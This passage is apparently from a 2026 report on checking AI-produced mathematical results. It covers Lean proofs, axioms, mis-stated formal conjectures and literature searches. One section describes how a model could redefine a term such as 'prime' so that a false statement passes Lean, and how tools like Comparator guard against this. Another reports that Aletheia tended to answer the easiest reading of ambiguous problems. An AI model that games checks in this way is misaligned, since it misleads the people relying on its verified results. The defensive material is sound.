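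The ranges are wide because a difficult task uses more of the allowance than a quick question. The lowest of the earlier estimates for a catalogue of 168 results was 380 attempts. If each attempt took one message in Chat, that many would have taken just under two weeks on the $200 plan and nearly eight weeks on the $100 plan.

These figures have since changed. OpenAI doubled the Work and Codex allowance on the $100 plan at the end of October, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). When GPT-6.2 came out, a billing error made the new models use less of most subscribers' allowance than OpenAI intended. OpenAI corrected the error in late November, and users now reach their limits 40% faster with Astra, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*. The same allowance therefore covers about 71% as much work as it did in the model's first week. Mint's *ChatGPT users may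 hit limits faster as OpenAI combines Chat and Work* reports that OpenAI is also merging the Chat and Work allowances, with a wider rollout in December.

A user who reaches a limit may end up with a weaker model. In October, ChatGPT automatically moved subscribers on the $200 plan from GPT-6 Pro to an older model once they had used their weekly allowance, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Anyone cataloguing results would need to record which model produced each one.

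OpenAI charges developers $0.40 per million tokens for input it has stored from an earlier request, instead of the standard $8. This makes long Lean loops much cheaper. If an agent sends the same 100,000 tokens of notes and code fifty times, that input costs $40 at the standard price but about $2 at the stored rate. The standard price applies to requests with fewer than 272,000 input tokens, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

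### Rules for users under 18

A sixteen-year-old may use ChatGPT with a parent's or legal guardian's permission. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, or higher where a country requires it. The *Europe Terms of Use* also tell users under 18 to ask a parent or guardian to read the terms with them. The *Business terms*, which cover developers' access, forbid customers from letting minors use the services without a parent's or guardian's consent.

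Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users in ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes this version as "the same capable ChatGPT" with age-appropriate protections, which suggests that it is no weaker at mathematics.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can turn off internet access for code that ChatGPT Work runs, which is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Turning it off could prevent that code from downloading Lean's library or searching an online database of conjectures.

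Some features are for adults only, including "dots", which are agents that keep working on a goal between conversations. The release notes list no age limit for Codex Cloud, where a task can continue while the user's computer is asleep.

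## Checking the result in Lean

By the November count, Lean had verified the stated results of 87 of Davis's entries and parts of another 38. A complete Lean proof settles whether the stated result is true, while a partial one leaves people to check the rest of the argument.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains a statement, such as that n² + n + 41 is odd for every whole number n, followed by a proof of it. People and models usually write the proof as a series of short commands called tactics. A tactic might rearrange a formula or split the problem into cases. Lean keeps a list of what the proof still has to show, and the proof is finished when the list is empty.

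Some tactics are complicated programs that could contain mistakes, so Lean does not rely on them for correctness. They produce a proof term, which records the reasoning in Lean's most basic language. A small program called the kernel then checks the term against the statement, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains.

The method depends on a close connection between programming and logic, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* mentions. In Lean, a statement works like a data type, and a proof is an item of that type. A proof that n² + n + 41 is odd for every n is a function that takes any n and returns a proof for that n. The kernel checks the rule by which the function builds its output, since it cannot run the function on infinitely many numbers, much as a compiler can confirm that a function always returns text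 without trying every input.

Most proofs also cite results from Mathlib. The library already contains the fact that n × (n + 1) is even, so a proof that n² + n + 41 is odd only has to rewrite n² + n as n × (n + 1), cite that fact and show that adding 41 gives an odd number. Citing Mathlib adds no new assumptions, because Lean has checked its proofs too. If a theorem is missing from Mathlib, even a famous one, someone has to prove it in Lean before a complete Lean proof can use it.

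### A counterexample in one line

Some counterexamples are very easy to check. In 1769 Leonhard Euler proposed a conjecture about sums of powers, which implies that four positive fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin disproved it in 1966 with an example from a computer search:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. With Mathlib loaded, one line of Lean states the equation and proves it:

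`theorem fifth_powers : 27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5 := by norm_num`

The statement is the part between the colon and the `:=` sign. The tactic `norm_num` does arithmetic with specific numbers, so it works out both sides and produces the proof term. This theorem does not mention Euler's conjecture, so a formal disproof needs a few more lines that assume the conjecture is true, apply it to these five numbers and reach a contradiction.

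Finding the numbers was the hard part, but Lean can check them without a record of how Lander and Parkin found them. The same is true when a model finds a counterexample after hours of failed attempts.

A general proof has to cover every case, so it can be much longer than a check of a single example. In November GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 1,794 lines of Lean to prove one theorem in algebra. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, has about 17 million lines. The length of a Lean file is a poor guide to its importance, since one line was enough to check the counterexample that disproved a conjecture nearly two centuries old.

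### Gaps and axioms

A file can compile even if it still contains a "sorry". Lean gives a warning but lets the rest of the file use the unproved statement, which could be false.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add one, so a user could add a conjecture as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line by citing the axiom. The kernel would accept the proof because the conclusion does follow from the axiom.

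The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, reveals both problems. It lists every axiom behind the theorem, including those behind any result that the theorem cites. Proofs that use Mathlib normally depend on some or all of three standard axioms:

- `propext` lets a proof treat two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same number.
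- `Classical.choice` supplies an object of a certain kind once someone has proved that at least one exists.

Most mathematicians use these principles without comment. A gap appears in the list as `sorryAx`, and an axiom that the user added appears under its own name.

The tactic `native_decide` also adds an axiom. It speeds up long calculations by running them as compiled code outside the kernel, so accepting the result means trusting the compiler as well. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, counts a proof as a failure if it uses "sorry", `native_decide` or a new axiom, according to Schock (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra liefert Lean-Beweis für ein Mathe-Theorem*.

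### Protection against tricks and bugs

A model can also make a theorem easy to prove by changing a definition. If a file redefined "prime" to include every whole number, Lean would accept a proof that n² + n + 41 is always prime, and the axiom list would look normal.

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026) describes how Meta's researchers guard against this when they test models. They copy the finished proof into a fresh version of the original project and run a program called Comparator, which checks that the proof establishes exactly the original statement, leaves the fixed definitions unchanged and uses only permitted axioms. Lean's public leaderboard for formalization problems also uses Comparator. Someone working on a problem from *Formal Conjectures* could do the same, with the collection's published statement as the original.

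The kernel itself could contain a mistake, and Lean has had bugs. The usual protection is to check the proof again with a kernel that other people wrote in another programming language, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in both. Meta's researchers use one called Nanoda.

The most prominent use of this kind of cross-checking was on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20 as Lean code that nobody could read in full. According to Hindustan Times, the non-profit that develops Lean reported "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* adds that independent mathematicians had run several proof-checkers on the code. The proof could be wrong only if all of those programs had unnoticed bugs.

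A complete proof that passes these tests proves the statement in the file. Whether that statement is the published conjecture is a separate question.

### What "partially formalized" can mean

The 38 partially formalized entries could be in several different states. Besides the bare statement without a proof, there are three common ones:

| What the Lean file contains | What Lean has confirmed | What a reader still has to trust |
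|---|---|---|
| A main proof with gaps | The result follows if someone can fill every gap | Each statement marked "sorry" |
| Some lemmas (intermediate results) but no main proof | Each lemma is true | The written argument that combines them |
| A main proof that assumes a published theorem | The result follows from that theorem | The published proof and the Lean version of the theorem's statement |

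The number of gaps is a poor measure of how much of a proof is missing. A proof that n² + n + 41 is always odd might have one gap, for the claim that n × (n + 1) is even, which a reader could quickly prove. Another file's only gap might contain nearly the whole difficulty of the conjecture. Filling a single gap can take a lot of supporting work. Some tasks in Meta's benchmark give the model only one "sorry" to replace. In GPT-6 Astra's successful solutions to those tasks, 93% of the proof code was in supporting definitions and lemmas that the model had added, and the rest was in the proof that replaced the "sorry".

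Checked lemmas are useful because nobody has to reread their proofs, but the mistake may be in the step that combines them. Suppose a written proof divides a problem into five cases and Lean has verified a lemma for each. If the author missed a sixth case, the conclusion may still be false even though all five lemmas are correct. Running `#print axioms` on the lemmas would not reveal the missing case, since their proofs have no gaps.

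Assuming a published theorem is often the least worrying of the three. A theorem that is in standard textbooks and has been used by many people for decades is unlikely to be false. The greater danger is mistranslating it into Lean. For example, if a theorem is true for positive numbers but false for zero, a Lean version that leaves out the word "positive" is false, and a false assumption can be used to prove anything. A reader should therefore compare the assumed statement with the original source word by word. A recent theorem from a paper that few people have read needs more caution.

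An author can also write the assumption into the result, for example "if theorem T holds, then the conjecture is true". Lean can verify that statement with no gaps and a normal list of axioms. A catalogue entry that states this conditional version could correctly be listed as verified, even though the conjecture still depends on T. Readers would have to check the theorem's statement to see this, because the axiom list does not show it. It is not known whether any of Davis's entries take this form.

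### How often models complete a formal proof

Formalization often comes after the discovery. For the ten results OpenAI produced in August, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. So someone with a written proof and a strong model can ask how likely the model is to finish the Lean version.

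AutoformBench measures something close to this. It consists of 341 theorems from 24 sources in advanced mathematics, mostly open university courses. Specialists wrote the Lean statements, and the model has to translate the ordinary written proofs into Lean. The theorems go beyond what Mathlib directly covers, so the model usually has to build some of the missing theory first. Each model had one attempt at each theorem and could spend up to $200.

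GPT-6 Astra completed 281 of the 341 tasks, or 82%. It solved 66 that none of the other eight models could, and missed only one that another model solved. No model solved the remaining 59. Arnal and colleagues found little sign that models were better in some areas of mathematics than in others. Difficulty depended more on how much missing theory a task required. The nine models' average success rate was 66% on tasks with one gap to fill and 33% on tasks with more than one.

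GPT-5.6 Sol solved few tasks when it could not run Lean as it worked. It solved 163 of 230 one-gap tasks when it could run Lean and react to errors, but only six when it had to answer in a single reply without any tools. On a set of 72 problems, it solved 43 or 44 with every tool available, but only four when it could search files and the library but not run Lean. A user who asks a chatbot for Lean code and copies the answer would probably get a file that does not compile.

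Trying again with the same model helped little. Meta's researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times on the 72 problems, and 69 had the same outcome every time. Together, the three attempts solved 45, one more than the best single attempt. Finding a proof in the first place appears to be less predictable. Someone with an unfinished Lean proof may do better to switch to a stronger model than to try again with the same one.

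These results do not transfer directly to Davis's entries. The theorems in the benchmark were already known to be true, and each came with a written proof from a textbook or course. A new proof from a model may contain an error, and a proof with an error cannot be formalized in Lean as written. An entry may therefore lack a Lean proof because it is recent, because it needs mathematics that Mathlib lacks, or because an attempt to formalize it exposed a mistake.

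Cost is probably not the main obstacle. At $200 each, attempts on all 81 entries without a reported complete Lean proof would cost at most $16,200 at developers' prices. The 1.2-million-line unit distance proof suggests that some research arguments would need more than $200, but a good number should need much less.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the gap theorem

GPT-6.2 Astra, the model Davis used, has done even better. By November 18, it had completed 49 of the 56 tasks (88%) in Vals AI's Autoform-Hard, which consists of the hardest AutoformBench tasks. Schock reports that GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 both solved the same 48. A one-task lead is too small to show that GPT-6.2 Astra is generally better. But all three models scored higher on the hardest tasks than GPT-6 Astra did on the full set, which suggests rapid progress, even allowing for differences in how Meta and Vals AI ran their tests.

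The extra task involved a 2006 theorem by the mathematician Agata Smoktunowicz about how fast algebras grow. Algebras are systems whose elements can be added and multiplied, such as polynomials. For polynomials in one variable, the building blocks up to degree n are 1, x, x², ..., xⁿ, so their number grows in proportion to n. With two variables it grows in proportion to n², and with three, n³. The exponent is called the Gelfand–Kirillov dimension, or GK dimension. In less familiar algebras, it may not be a whole number.

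Smoktunowicz proved that the GK dimension of certain algebras is never strictly between 2 and 3. These algebras are built up in layers, and the product of two non-zero elements is never zero.

The published proof is six pages long because it relies on three earlier theorems, none of which is in Mathlib. GPT-6.2 Astra could have assumed them, but that would have been a failure under the benchmark's rules. It could instead have proved all three in Lean first, which might have been a much larger job.

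The model found another argument instead. It began much like the published proof, then introduced a quantity it called "capacity", which measures how much a space of elements grows when every element is multiplied by a fixed set of building blocks. Faisal reports that Vals AI reviewed the code and did not find this argument in the 2006 paper or an earlier one from 1995. According to Vals AI, the model's proof is the first known formal proof of the theorem.

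GPT-6.2 Astra had three hours and a budget of $200. After about 47 minutes and $8, it submitted a proof with a gap in the general case and reported the task as unsolved. The rules do not let a model give up before it has spent $20, so the system made it continue. The model completed the proof 39 minutes later, and the whole run cost $21.58.

The model produced a complete proof less than an hour after its first submission, which was a typical partial formalization. A person in charge of the run might easily have stopped at that submission and recorded the result as partial. Some of the 38 entries in Davis's catalogue could be equally close to a complete proof, but one successful run is not enough to estimate how many.

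The example also shows that a Lean proof need not follow the written proof it accompanies. Lean has verified Smoktunowicz's theorem, but this run did not check the argument in the 2006 paper. The same could be true of any of Davis's entries that has both a written proof and a Lean proof. The result would be certain even if the written proof contained a mistake.

### Error rates without Lean

Naskręcki (2026) emphasises in *VIASM Mini-Course · Hanoi 2026 · Lecture 6* that a chatbot's proof in ordinary language is not guaranteed to be correct. Measured error rates vary widely with the model, the problems and the people who checked the answers.

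The worst figure comes from First Proof, the challenge OpenAI joined in February 2026. Eleven mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research and kept the solutions secret until the models had tried them. The problems were lemmas, which are technical steps in proving a larger result. When the organisers tested public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, the models confidently gave proofs for all ten problems. Only two of the proofs held up when experts read them, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

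OpenAI's own entries came from an unreleased model. After talking to experts, the company's chief scientist said that at least six of its ten answers were probably correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. OpenAI also acknowledged that the exercise was not a properly controlled evaluation, so the result is not a reliable success rate for the model.

Errors looked much rarer in OpenAI's October release. A day after the release, the company withdrew three of the 722 papers (about 0.4%) because of a sign error, according to a report collected in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn papers belonged to a group without Lean proofs.

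Sign errors are easy to make and hard to see. Suppose a proof needs x² − 2x + 2 to be positive for every x, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)² + 1. If the plus sign becomes a minus by mistake, the new expression, x² − 2x − 2, is −3 when x is 1. A tired reader could miss the change on page 30 of a long proof. Lean would reject the step because a false claim has no correct proof.

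The October error also spread from one paper, where it broke an argument, to two more that depended on a construction from that paper. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that this was not surprising and that people would probably find more mistakes. An error could spread in the same way through Davis's catalogue if some entries build on others, which is another reason to formalize widely used results first.

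The two error rates are not comparable. Experts examined every answer in First Proof, whereas the October figure covers only mistakes found within a day. OpenAI also selected the papers it released, and its October model was much newer than the public models of February. An 80% error rate among the 81 entries without a complete Lean proof would mean about 65 errors, while a 0.4% rate would probably mean none. GPT-6.2 Astra is far stronger than the February models, so 65 is almost certainly too high, but the October withdrawals do not justify assuming that every entry is right.

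### Checking a proof that is not in Lean

A reader can still do much to check any of these 81 entries. The easiest test is to recompute specific cases, which may be enough to settle a numerical counterexample. The reader can write a short program, or have a model that hasn't seen the original code write one, using exact integers so that rounding cannot affect the answer. In Euler's case, a pocket calculator that shows only ten digits might make two unequal sums look the same.

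Calculation can expose an error in a general proof but cannot rule one out. Testing the lemmas is often more useful than testing the final result, because a conjecture may be true even if the proposed proof is wrong, and testing the conclusion would then never reveal the mistake. A false lemma may fail for small numbers. For instance, if a proof claims that some quantity is always less than n², a program can check this for the first few thousand values of n.

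A second model can look for errors in the reasoning. According to Radar Digital, the LuminaBench project checked the 15 results it obtained with GPT-6.2 Astra in Lean and also used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit them. It makes sense to use a model from another company, because two copies of the same model may make the same mistake. The second model should get the proof in a new conversation, without the first model's claims that it is correct.

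The wording of the request also matters, because asking "Is this proof correct?" makes a yes more likely. It is better to ask the reviewer to find the first step that does not follow, and to give the exact statement and source of every theorem the proof cites so that the user can look them up. Models also report errors that are not there, so if the reviewer objects to a step, the user can ask for a small example in which that step fails. Agreement between two models makes a proof more believable, but it is much weaker evidence than a complete Lean proof.

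Some proofs will still need review by a specialist. Few mathematicians have time to read dozens of long arguments from a stranger, so a short, specific question is more likely to get an answer. It could come with a two- or three-sentence statement of the result, the hardest step in the proof and a list of the parts Lean has already checked. If Lean has checked every lemma except one, the specialist may need to read only a page instead of the whole paper.

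## Confirming that the result answers the conjecture and is new

Once Lean accepts a proof, someone still has to confirm that the proved statement is the published conjecture and that nobody had already settled it, because Lean can check neither. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the author intended.

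### A false disproof of Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. Every even number has the form 2n, so the conjecture covers every whole number n that is at least 2. In Lean it could look like this:

`∀ n : ℕ, 2 ≤ n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = 2 * n`

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and". ℕ stands for the whole numbers from 0 upward. It is easy to leave out the condition `2 ≤ n →`:

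`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = 2 * n`

This version is false. When n is 1, the two primes would have to add up to 2, but the smallest possible sum of two primes is 4. A model could disprove the statement in a few lines, and Lean would accept the disproof. The file would have no gaps and a normal list of axioms. Comparator would pass it too if its reference copy had the same mistake. But the disproof would not apply to 4, 6, 8 or any other number that Goldbach's conjecture covers.

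The counterexample makes the mistake easy to spot. Computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number from 4 to four quintillion, so a failure at 2 must come from the wording. With a less familiar conjecture, the user may not know which cases it is meant to cover.

### How a formal statement goes wrong

Missing conditions often let in degenerate (extreme) cases, such as zero or an empty set, that the conjecture's author never meant to include. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A version that only requires a, b and c to be in ℕ is false, because all three can be 0.

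Lean's rules for arithmetic cause other mistakes. Subtraction in ℕ stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a conjecture that contains n − 10 can change meaning when n is below 10. Division in ℕ drops the remainder, so 7/2 is 3 and 1/2 is 0. Lean also defines division by zero to give 0, even for real numbers.

The division rule can turn a hard conjecture into a trivial theorem. The Erdős–Straus conjecture is that for every n from 2 upward, 4/n is the sum of three fractions of the form 1/x. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. With division in ℕ, 4/n is 0 for every n above 4, and so is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2. The cases n = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. Lean would accept a short proof of something that looks like the conjecture, and this time there would be no suspicious counterexample to warn the user.

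The original statement of a problem can also be flawed. The question in Erdős problem 978 was whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are "(k − 2)-power-free". For k = 5, this means that the value is not divisible by the cube of any prime. If every value of f is a multiple of 8, none qualifies, and the answer is no for an uninteresting reason. Several attempts to write the problem in Lean exposed such gaps, and the published question now has extra conditions to exclude these cases.

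At least 83% of the 291 incorrect statements that contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed resulted from errors in translating accurate and explicit wording into Lean. A later audit of 100 statements, a mixture of solved problems and simpler test statements, found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of those had changed only slightly and were still reasonable problems, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended, so a model could prove one of those three without proving the real result.

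These errors got past reviewers who knew both Lean and the subject. A statement that a model writes for itself and nobody reviews is probably riskier. A wrong statement doesn't always ruin the result, though. The Lean version of Erdős problem 124 accidentally included an extra assumption, but the AI system's proof didn't use it, so the proof also worked for the correct version.

### Lean files that prove a different result

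A correct Lean file can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. In around 38 cases (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. If one of Davis's entries had the same gap, the correct label would be "partially formalized".

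A formal statement is also harder to check when it relies on long new definitions. A Lean user can check the Goldbach statement in a minute because Mathlib already defines prime numbers. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, needs more than 10,000 lines of new code to define its terms. An error in any of those definitions could change the meaning of the final statement.

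The company Axiom had the same difficulty with its proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If a definition had left a group off the list, the statement would be false and no proof should exist. This reasoning is less helpful for an error that makes a theorem easier to prove, as in the Erdős–Straus example.

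The Riemann hypothesis proof avoided the problem of unchecked definitions by using a one-line definition already in Mathlib, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. For its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, OpenAI used the statement from *Formal Conjectures* with only technical changes. In January 2026, by contrast, someone else claimed a Navier–Stokes proof based on a statement from another repository. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Lean user Tomas Skrivan remembered that repository as mostly AI-generated and thought the statement was wrong.

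### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025, GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website, and an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that the model had solved them. The mistake came from reading "open" as "unsolved". In the Erdős section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems on the site were labeled open.

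GPT-5 was still useful for the kind of literature search that a person should do before calling a result new. Sawhney and Sellke also list ten other problems for which it found significant partial progress in older papers, and a misprint that it helped correct.

Liam Price and Kevin Barreto had a similar disappointment a few months before their success with problem 1196. At Christmas 2025 they used ChatGPT to solve an Erdős problem that was still listed as open, but someone had already solved it. Unlike GPT-5 in October, the model had produced its own argument, so only a search of the literature could have revealed the earlier solution.

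An earlier solution may be somewhere few researchers would look. GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős problem 397 in January 2026, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the same question had appeared in a 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts also miss earlier solutions, and according to *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Terence Tao solved problem 987 and formalized the solution without knowing that Erdős had already solved it.

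### Google DeepMind's study of 700 problems

Google DeepMind measured how often these things happen. Between December 2 and 9, 2025, its researchers gave an AI agent called Aletheia all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language, checks them and revises them, and it can search the web. It returned 212 answers that it judged potentially correct. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, report that mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of them:

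| Verdict | Answers | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct but beside the point | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, but the solution was already known | 9 | 4.5% |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

The 50 answers in the second row solved a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. Feng and colleagues found that when the wording was at all ambiguous, Aletheia tended to answer the easiest interpretation.

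Aletheia had found five of the nine known solutions in existing papers. It worked out the other four itself, and people later found earlier solutions to these in the literature. One was a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors did not seem to realise that they had answered a question of Erdős. The researchers read through Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not copied the four solutions, but they could not rule out that it had absorbed one during training and reproduced it without identifying the source.

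Two of the four new results settled a whole problem, and the other two each answered one part. The team's experts thought none of the four was enough for a research paper on its own.

Lean would have exposed the errors in the 137 wrong answers, but it would not have been enough to identify the four new results among the 63 correct ones. Of the other 59 (94% of the correct answers), 50 answered the wrong question and nine were already known. A carefully reviewed Lean statement of the conjecture would have excluded many of the 50, but not the nine known solutions.

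These percentages should not be applied to Davis's catalogue, because Aletheia used a model from November 2025, and Feng and colleagues say that even its January successor was much stronger. The 13 answers that addressed the right question also do not give a success rate for 700 unsolved problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that the 13 include both new solutions and old ones that Aletheia looked up, and that nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

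The survey gives a slightly different split, with five new results and eight known ones. Neither paper explains the difference, but it could have arisen if someone found an earlier solution to one of the five. Feng and colleagues warn that their count of new results is an upper limit, because further searching can only reduce it.

### Why it is harder to know what is still open

Until recently, the main risk to a result's novelty was a forgotten old solution, but now the conjecture may also have been solved within the past week. A company can release hundreds of results in a day, as OpenAI did in October, and they may be posted in a code repository or on a company's website long before they appear in a journal or on a problem list. LuminaBench posts its results on GitHub, and Left to Solve lists reported solutions on its own site. Davis's catalogue may also contain an answer.

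A paper's title may not name the conjecture it settles. OpenAI's August release included a paper on multicolor Ramsey numbers, a topic in the mathematics of networks, and another on extremal numbers. According to thezvi, the first also settled Erdős problem 183 and the second settled problems 146 and 180. Searching the release only for "Erdős problem 146" might have missed the second paper.

Problem lists lag behind new results. Tao's community wiki tracks AI results on the Erdős problems, but when *From Solvers to Research* consulted it on September 4, the latest data were from June 30. Anyone relying on the wiki that day would have missed the August results.

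Other collections have had to remove problems for the same reason. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, moved four of them to its solved section after people or AI systems resolved them in 2026. *Formal Conjectures* has reclassified 17 of a fixed set of 100 open statements as solved. Three of the 17 had never been open, because the literature already contained the answers.

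However, a claimed solution doesn't always settle a conjecture. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers, and *OpenFrontiers* removed one supposedly solved problem after an audit found a fault in the group the solution constructed. Someone who finds an earlier claim should check whether its proof has been withdrawn or found faulty, and whether it covers the whole conjecture or only some cases.

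### A checking procedure

A person with a new Lean proof could go through these steps in order:

1. **Find the original conjecture.** Copy the wording from the paper that proposed it, and look for later corrections. A problem list may have shortened the question or changed its meaning.
2. **Read the Lean statement.** Read every definition that does not come from Mathlib as well. Then ask a person or a model that has not seen the original to translate the Lean code back into ordinary language, and compare the two versions.
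3. **Test small and extreme cases.** Try 0, 1 and the empty set where they make sense. For a disproof, look at the case that breaks the statement and ask whether the conjecture's author meant to include it.
4. **Run the Lean checks.** Compile the file, list the axioms and run Comparator against an independent copy of the statement.
5. **Search the older literature.** Look up the original paper and the papers that cite it. Search for the conjecture under other names and for stronger theorems that would imply it.
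6. **Search recent releases.** Include company repositories, recent preprints, discussion threads and public catalogues.
7. **Ask someone who knows the subject.** The person who proposed the conjecture is often the best choice.
8. **Search again on the day of publication.** Someone else may have posted a solution in the meantime.

The user can do part of step 3 in Lean. For Goldbach's conjecture, the user could prove that the formula works when n is 2, 3 and 4, then try n = 1, which the correct version excludes and which makes the faulty version false. *Formal Conjectures* includes 2,144 such test statements. A very quick proof of a supposedly hard conjecture is also a good reason to reread the statement.

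A model can do much of the searching in steps 5 and 6, but the user needs to open each paper it cites and find the theorem. Feng and colleagues found that Aletheia rarely invented papers once it had learned to use web search, but it could still misquote real ones. In one answer it attributed a "classical result" to a 1976 paper that does not contain it. The user also shouldn't treat the references in the proof as a complete search. In an October test by First Proof (2026), reviewers judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

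Even a careful search cannot prove that no earlier solution exists, so "no earlier solution found as of November 26" is more accurate in an entry than "first solution". If an earlier solution later turns up, the new proof may still be different, as happened with Erdős problem 281, where the AI's argument differed from the one in the literature. The entry could then stay in the catalogue as a new proof of a known result.

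LuminaBench, the project that reported 15 results with GPT-6.2 Astra, covers part of this procedure. Radar Digital describes a four-stage protocol that includes the following checks:

- The project produces a written mathematical proof.
- Lean checks the formal version. It accepted the five newest proofs without warnings and with only the three permitted axioms.
- Claude Opus 5.5 compares the formal statements with the published conjectures. It did this for the five newest papers.
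- Separate Python programs check particular examples and calculations.

The Python programs can show that a formula in the Lean file gives the numbers in the original paper. None of these checks would reveal an earlier solution, though. Radar Digital also found no independent academic review of the full set of papers. A similar protocol would make it more believable that the statements in Davis's entries match the conjectures, but it would not establish whether the results are new.

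### What a catalogue entry should record

An outsider should be able to repeat the checks without asking the person who did them. The entry needs the exact wording of the conjecture, a link to the original source, and the date of the version used. The stated result should appear next to the conjecture, labeled as covering the whole conjecture, some cases, or a variant. If the original wording was ambiguous, the entry should say which reading the proof uses.

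For the Lean proof, the record should include the code, the name of the main theorem, the list of axioms and the versions of Lean and Mathlib. The versions matter because a library update can change what a statement means. A commit hash, which identifies an exact version of a set of files, lets readers confirm that they have the same code. If the statement came from *Formal Conjectures*, the record should also identify which version of *Formal Conjectures* was used.

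The search for earlier solutions should have its own record, listing the date, places searched, search terms and any near misses. "No earlier solution found" is much more informative when readers can see that the search covered the original paper's citations and OpenAI's October release. If a specialist checked the statement or the literature, the entry should name that person, with permission, and describe what they checked.

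The catalogue should keep a dated history of corrections. If someone finds an earlier solution or a missing condition, the entry should be marked "already known" or "wrong statement" rather than deleted, so that readers can see how often the checks fail and judge the other entries accordingly.

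## Judging the value of the results and assigning credit

Lean can confirm that a result is true and a literature search can suggest that it is new, but neither shows whether anyone needs it. The count of 168 gives every entry in Davis's catalogue the same weight, whereas mathematicians judge a result by how much other work refers to the conjecture, what follows from settling it, and whether the proof contains a method that works elsewhere.

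### Mentions in other papers

Mentions are the easiest of these to count. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved within the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI succeeds mainly by searching for counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, or 21%. The two samples probably overlap, so the second figure is not an independent check on the first.

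These numbers suggest that solving a long list of less-known conjectures may not be worth much. If a third of the most-discussed problems can be solved in half a year, the fact that nobody had solved an obscure one is weak evidence that it was hard. A ranking by mentions would also put most obscure conjectures, including the many in the OEIS that have no references, at or near the bottom. Adding up many low scores doesn't help much, because a hundred conjectures with one mention each are worth less than one that a hundred papers discuss.

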